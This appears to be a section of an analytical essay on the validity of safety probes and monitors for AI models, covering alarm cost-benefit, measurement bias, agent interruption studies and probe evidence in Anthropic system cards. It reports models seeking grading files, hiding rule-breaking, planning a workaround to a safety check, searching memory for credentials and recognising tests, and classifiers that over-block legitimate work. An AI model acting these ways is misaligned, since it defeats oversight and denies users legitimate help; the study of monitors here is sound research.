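| Block an answer | The user, who loses a legitimate answer | People whom the answer helps someone to harm | Harm prevented and legitimate work lost, compared with not blocking |
| Escalate a conversation to a reviewer or second monitor | The operator, who pays for the check, and the user, who may lose time or privacy | The same people | How often the check changes the outcome, and what it costs |
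| Interrupt an agent | The user, whose task may fail | The user and anyone the agent's actions harm | The same tasks run with and without interruptions |
| Support a release decision | The developer, and users who have to wait | Users and the public after release | Whether the probe improved predictions of behaviour after release |
| Train the model | Users of a model that has learnt to avoid something harmless | Users of a model that keeps the fault | Comparison with a model trained without the signal, on measures that played no part in training |

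### Blocking or escalating a conversation

Gao suggests valuing an alarm policy by subtracting the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor from the benefit of detection. With the base rate written out, the value per conversation is

net benefit = πdB − (1 − π)fC − M

where π, d and f are again the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. B is the benefit of catching one harmful conversation, C the cost of one false alarm and M the cost of running the monitor. Take the earlier example, with one harmful conversation in 10,000, 90 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms. If M is negligible, the policy is worthwhile only if B is more than 111 times C.

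If the action is a refusal, that condition may hold for help with a biological weapon but not for help with a minor prank. Escalating to a second monitor makes C much smaller, perhaps a few seconds of computing time. It also makes B somewhat smaller, because the second monitor will miss some harmful conversations.

The right action also depends on who the users are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes probes for three kinds of cyber activity. These are prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, high-risk uses that can also be legitimate, such as developing exploits, and common uses with some potential for harm, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocked nothing when these probes fired, because it had given the model only to vetted organisations that defend software. For models on general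 release, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk ones. The card's section on these probes gives no error rates, so readers can't estimate the net benefit of either policy.

Users can respond to a false alarm only if they know about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that restrict what Fable 5 does on several subjects, including the development of advanced language models. These classifiers may not be probes, but the restriction affects users the same way whatever produced the score. The first version of the safeguard on model development made Fable less effective on such requests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to this in a blog post titled *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

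Anthropic soon changed the safeguard so that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and its apps tell the user when this happens. Users who see this notice can rephrase the request or complain. Complaints help the operator find false alarms, which are otherwise hard to distinguish from correct alarms.

### A flaw in measurement or a choice of policy

Messick's condition distinguishes harm caused by a flaw in the measurement from harm that is a matter of policy. In an invented example, a forum uses a probe to hide abusive comments. Of 100,000 harmless comments, 10,000 mention that the writer is Muslim. If the word "Muslim" did not affect the score, 4 per cent of harmless comments would score above 2 and 1 per cent above 3, whether or not the writer is Muslim.

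Suppose the word "Muslim" adds 1 to a comment's score, and the forum hides comments that score above 3. A comment with the word is then hidden if the rest of its wording scores above 2. Now suppose instead that the probe ignores the word, but the forum lowers the threshold to 2 to catch more abuse.

| Harmless comments hidden | Word adds 1, threshold 3 | Word adds nothing, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
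| With the word | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) |
| Without the word | 900 of 90,000 (1%) | 3,600 of 90,000 (4%) |
| With the word, and still hidden after someone removes it | 100 | 400 |

Both arrangements hide the same 400 comments by Muslim writers. With the first probe, these writers write a tenth of the harmless comments but account for 31 per cent of the false alarms. Removing the word would restore 300 of their 400 comments, so the measurement is at fault. Raising the threshold would hide fewer comments, but the word would still add 1 to the score, so the remedy is to retrain or replace the probe.

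With the second probe, removing the word restores nothing. The harm comes from the forum's decision to accept 3,000 more false alarms than a threshold of 3 would have produced. The forum may be able to justify that decision by showing how much more abuse it catches, but a better measure of what the probe responds to would not show whether the decision was justified.

The distinction is harder to draw when people disagree about what the score is supposed to measure. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". For example, Fable's classifiers respond to topics related to biology. Flagging a student's harmless question about viruses is a correct detection if the target is the topic, but a false alarm if the target is dangerous requests. The student gets an answer from a weaker model in either case, so the developer has to justify this even if it defines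 the target broadly.

An overall error rate can also hide which users the errors affect. In Gao's prompt-injection test, the text monitor raised two false alarms at the 5 per cent limit, both in tasks that used the workplace chat program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3 per cent on those tasks and 2.7 per cent overall. Two cases are too few to establish a difference between programs, but an operator whose users mostly work in Slack could not rely on the overall rate.

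### Interrupting an agent

Interrupting an agent can make it fail at a task it would otherwise have completed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues studied this problem in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), which Gao cites. They trained a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the agent will fail at its task. They used 7,636 steps from two sets of tasks as training data and labelled each step by whether the whole attempt succeeded. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks that were not in its training data.

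The team then let the critic interrupt three agents, up to three times per task, whenever it put the probability of failure above 60 per cent. In one arrangement, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the system kept the action but warned the agent. The team tested each arrangement with the critic's raw probabilities and with corrected ones, making four versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

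| Tasks | Agent | No critic | With critic, range over four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA: questions that need several facts | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA: work for a general assistant | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld: simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
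| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

On the first two sets of tasks, no version did better than leaving the agent alone, and MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points. On the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed anyway, most versions helped slightly. The clearest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. Then

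change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen on 50 household tasks, p was about 89 per cent, r 12 per cent and d 56 per cent. The interruptions should therefore help if more than 82 per cent of tasks fail without them, as they did here. The team recommends running such a pilot before switching on any interruptions. But only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded in a typical run without the critic, so the estimate of d was rough.

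They conclude that an agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. The evidence for this is mixed. On HotPotQA, Qwen completed 51 per cent of tasks when the critic chose when to interrupt and 49 per cent when interruptions came at the same rate but at random moments, so the critic's timing helped little. They also estimated that interrupting only the attempts that were going to fail would add just 4 to 8 points. Yet, apart from chance differences between runs, disruptions come from false alarms, so fewer false alarms would have prevented much of the damage, even if the possible gains were small. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

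The AUROC that Vasudev and colleagues report may also have overstated how well the critic could choose which attempts to interrupt. It combines comparisons between different tasks with comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same task, which *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates. A critic could do well on the first kind just by recognising hard tasks, much as the earlier probe detected temptation rather than rule-breaking.

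This critic read text rather than activations, but the same calculation applies to a probe. Task success is only part of the result for a safety monitor, because an operator may reasonably accept some failed tasks to prevent an agent from leaking a password. To show a net benefit, the operator should run the same tasks with the alarm on and off, and count the harmful actions prevented and the legitimate tasks lost.

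### Probe evidence in system cards

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't easily calculate error rates for claims about the model's awareness or intentions, because nobody has reliable labels for either. Anthropic's system cards still use evidence for such claims from linear probes, sparse autoencoder features and a decoder that describes activations in words. The distinction between monitoring, representation and use claims applies to all three methods.

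The Mythos Preview card describes a search for worrying behaviour in transcripts from the model's training. The system flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature scored in the top 1 per cent of a comparison set. A language model then filtered them, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. Anthropic presents the results as evidence that probing is "a useful tool for monitoring for misalignment during model training". The search found real problems, such as the model looking for the files used to grade its work. This partly supports a monitoring claim, but successful detections do not show how many cases the search missed.

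Anthropic also writes that earlier versions of the model were "aware their actions were deceptive". The evidence is that features associated with concealment and manipulation were active while the model broke rules and hid what it had done. This gives some support to the claim that the model represented concealment. It doesn't establish awareness, since the features might also respond to the kind of text or code the model was writing.

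Anthropic's detailed analysis is more cautious than its summary. In one episode, a safety check stopped the model from using a dangerous setting, and the model planned a workaround. Anthropic concludes that the features show the model evading a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Yet the summary appears to include this episode among those that showed awareness of deception. Two months later, the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card again described the model as "aware that these actions are transgressive".

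The evidence that the model uses these features is stronger in some cases, because Anthropic also steered the model. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Subtracting the direction of a feature for unsafe code made it use ordinary methods instead. Adding the direction also reduced the searching, but because the model refused. These results support the claim that the model used the feature in this transcript, and they show that a higher score on the feature need not mean more dangerous behaviour. The experiments used earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic found that the effects of features often changed during later training, so the results are limited evidence about the released version.

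The card compares two methods of detecting evaluation awareness. The decoder's descriptions, together with the model's own words, indicated awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in simulated audits and about 0.3 per cent in internal coding work. A probe built from prompts that announce a test agreed only weakly with the decoder, and Anthropic calls the probe "somewhat noisy". Together, the two methods therefore give only weak evidence for a claim about what the model represents.

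Steering was more useful for the release decision. When Anthropic suppressed three directions related to evaluation and monitoring, misbehaviour in the audits increased moderately but stayed below the normal rate of two older models. The increase gives a rough idea of how much the model's awareness of being tested might have improved the results, if those directions capture that awareness.

A probe alone could mislead a developer in either direction about whether a model recognises a test. The usual probe in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* classified most user messages as tests once they were laid out like a benchmark. But both that probe and the probe with balanced training classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. A developer relying on either probe would see no sign that the model recognised these safety tests, even if it did.

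In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic is most clearly cautious about its probes for emotion concepts, which it used to study the model's possible welfare. It encourages "caution in interpreting these probe readings". The probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect the immediate context. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.46 with another model's ratings of the emotion in the answers. Anthropic takes the readings as signs of internal states that affect what the model writes, partly because steering along the probes' directions changes the model's behaviour. It does not take them as evidence for or against subjective experience, and its statements about awareness would be better if they were equally restrained.

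### Probes as training signals

Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes fixed training problems that it found through monitoring. In one training task, the model had to delete files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature associated with guilt became active. A person who reviews such a case can fix the task, and a false alarm wastes only the reviewer's time.

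If the score contributes directly to the model's reward, a false alarm discourages harmless behaviour and a miss leaves harmful behaviour unpunished, often without anyone looking at the case. Training a model against a probe can also change what the score means, so a lower score does not by itself show that the training worked. The developer needs separate evidence that the model behaves better.

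### Whether these effects belong to validity

Opponents of Messick's approach would treat most of these effects as policy matters. They would say the critic that harmed MiniMax's performance still predicted failure well, and that the mistake was interrupting the agent. Messick would say the evidence did not justify using the score that way. Under either view, an operator would turn off the interruptions.

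Whether the effects of acting on a score count as part of a probe's validity determines who has to provide evidence about them. If they do count, a developer can't call a probe valid for a use until someone has tested the action its alarms will trigger, and a new action requires a new test. If the effects are a matter of policy instead, the developer can publish error rates and leave each operator to test the action. That is more practical for a probe with many operators, but an operator may assume that a "validated" probe is already safe to act on.

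A flaw in the measurement, such as the extra point for the word "Muslim", is a problem of validity even on the policy view. Training against a probe also raises a question of validity on either view, because it can change what the score means.
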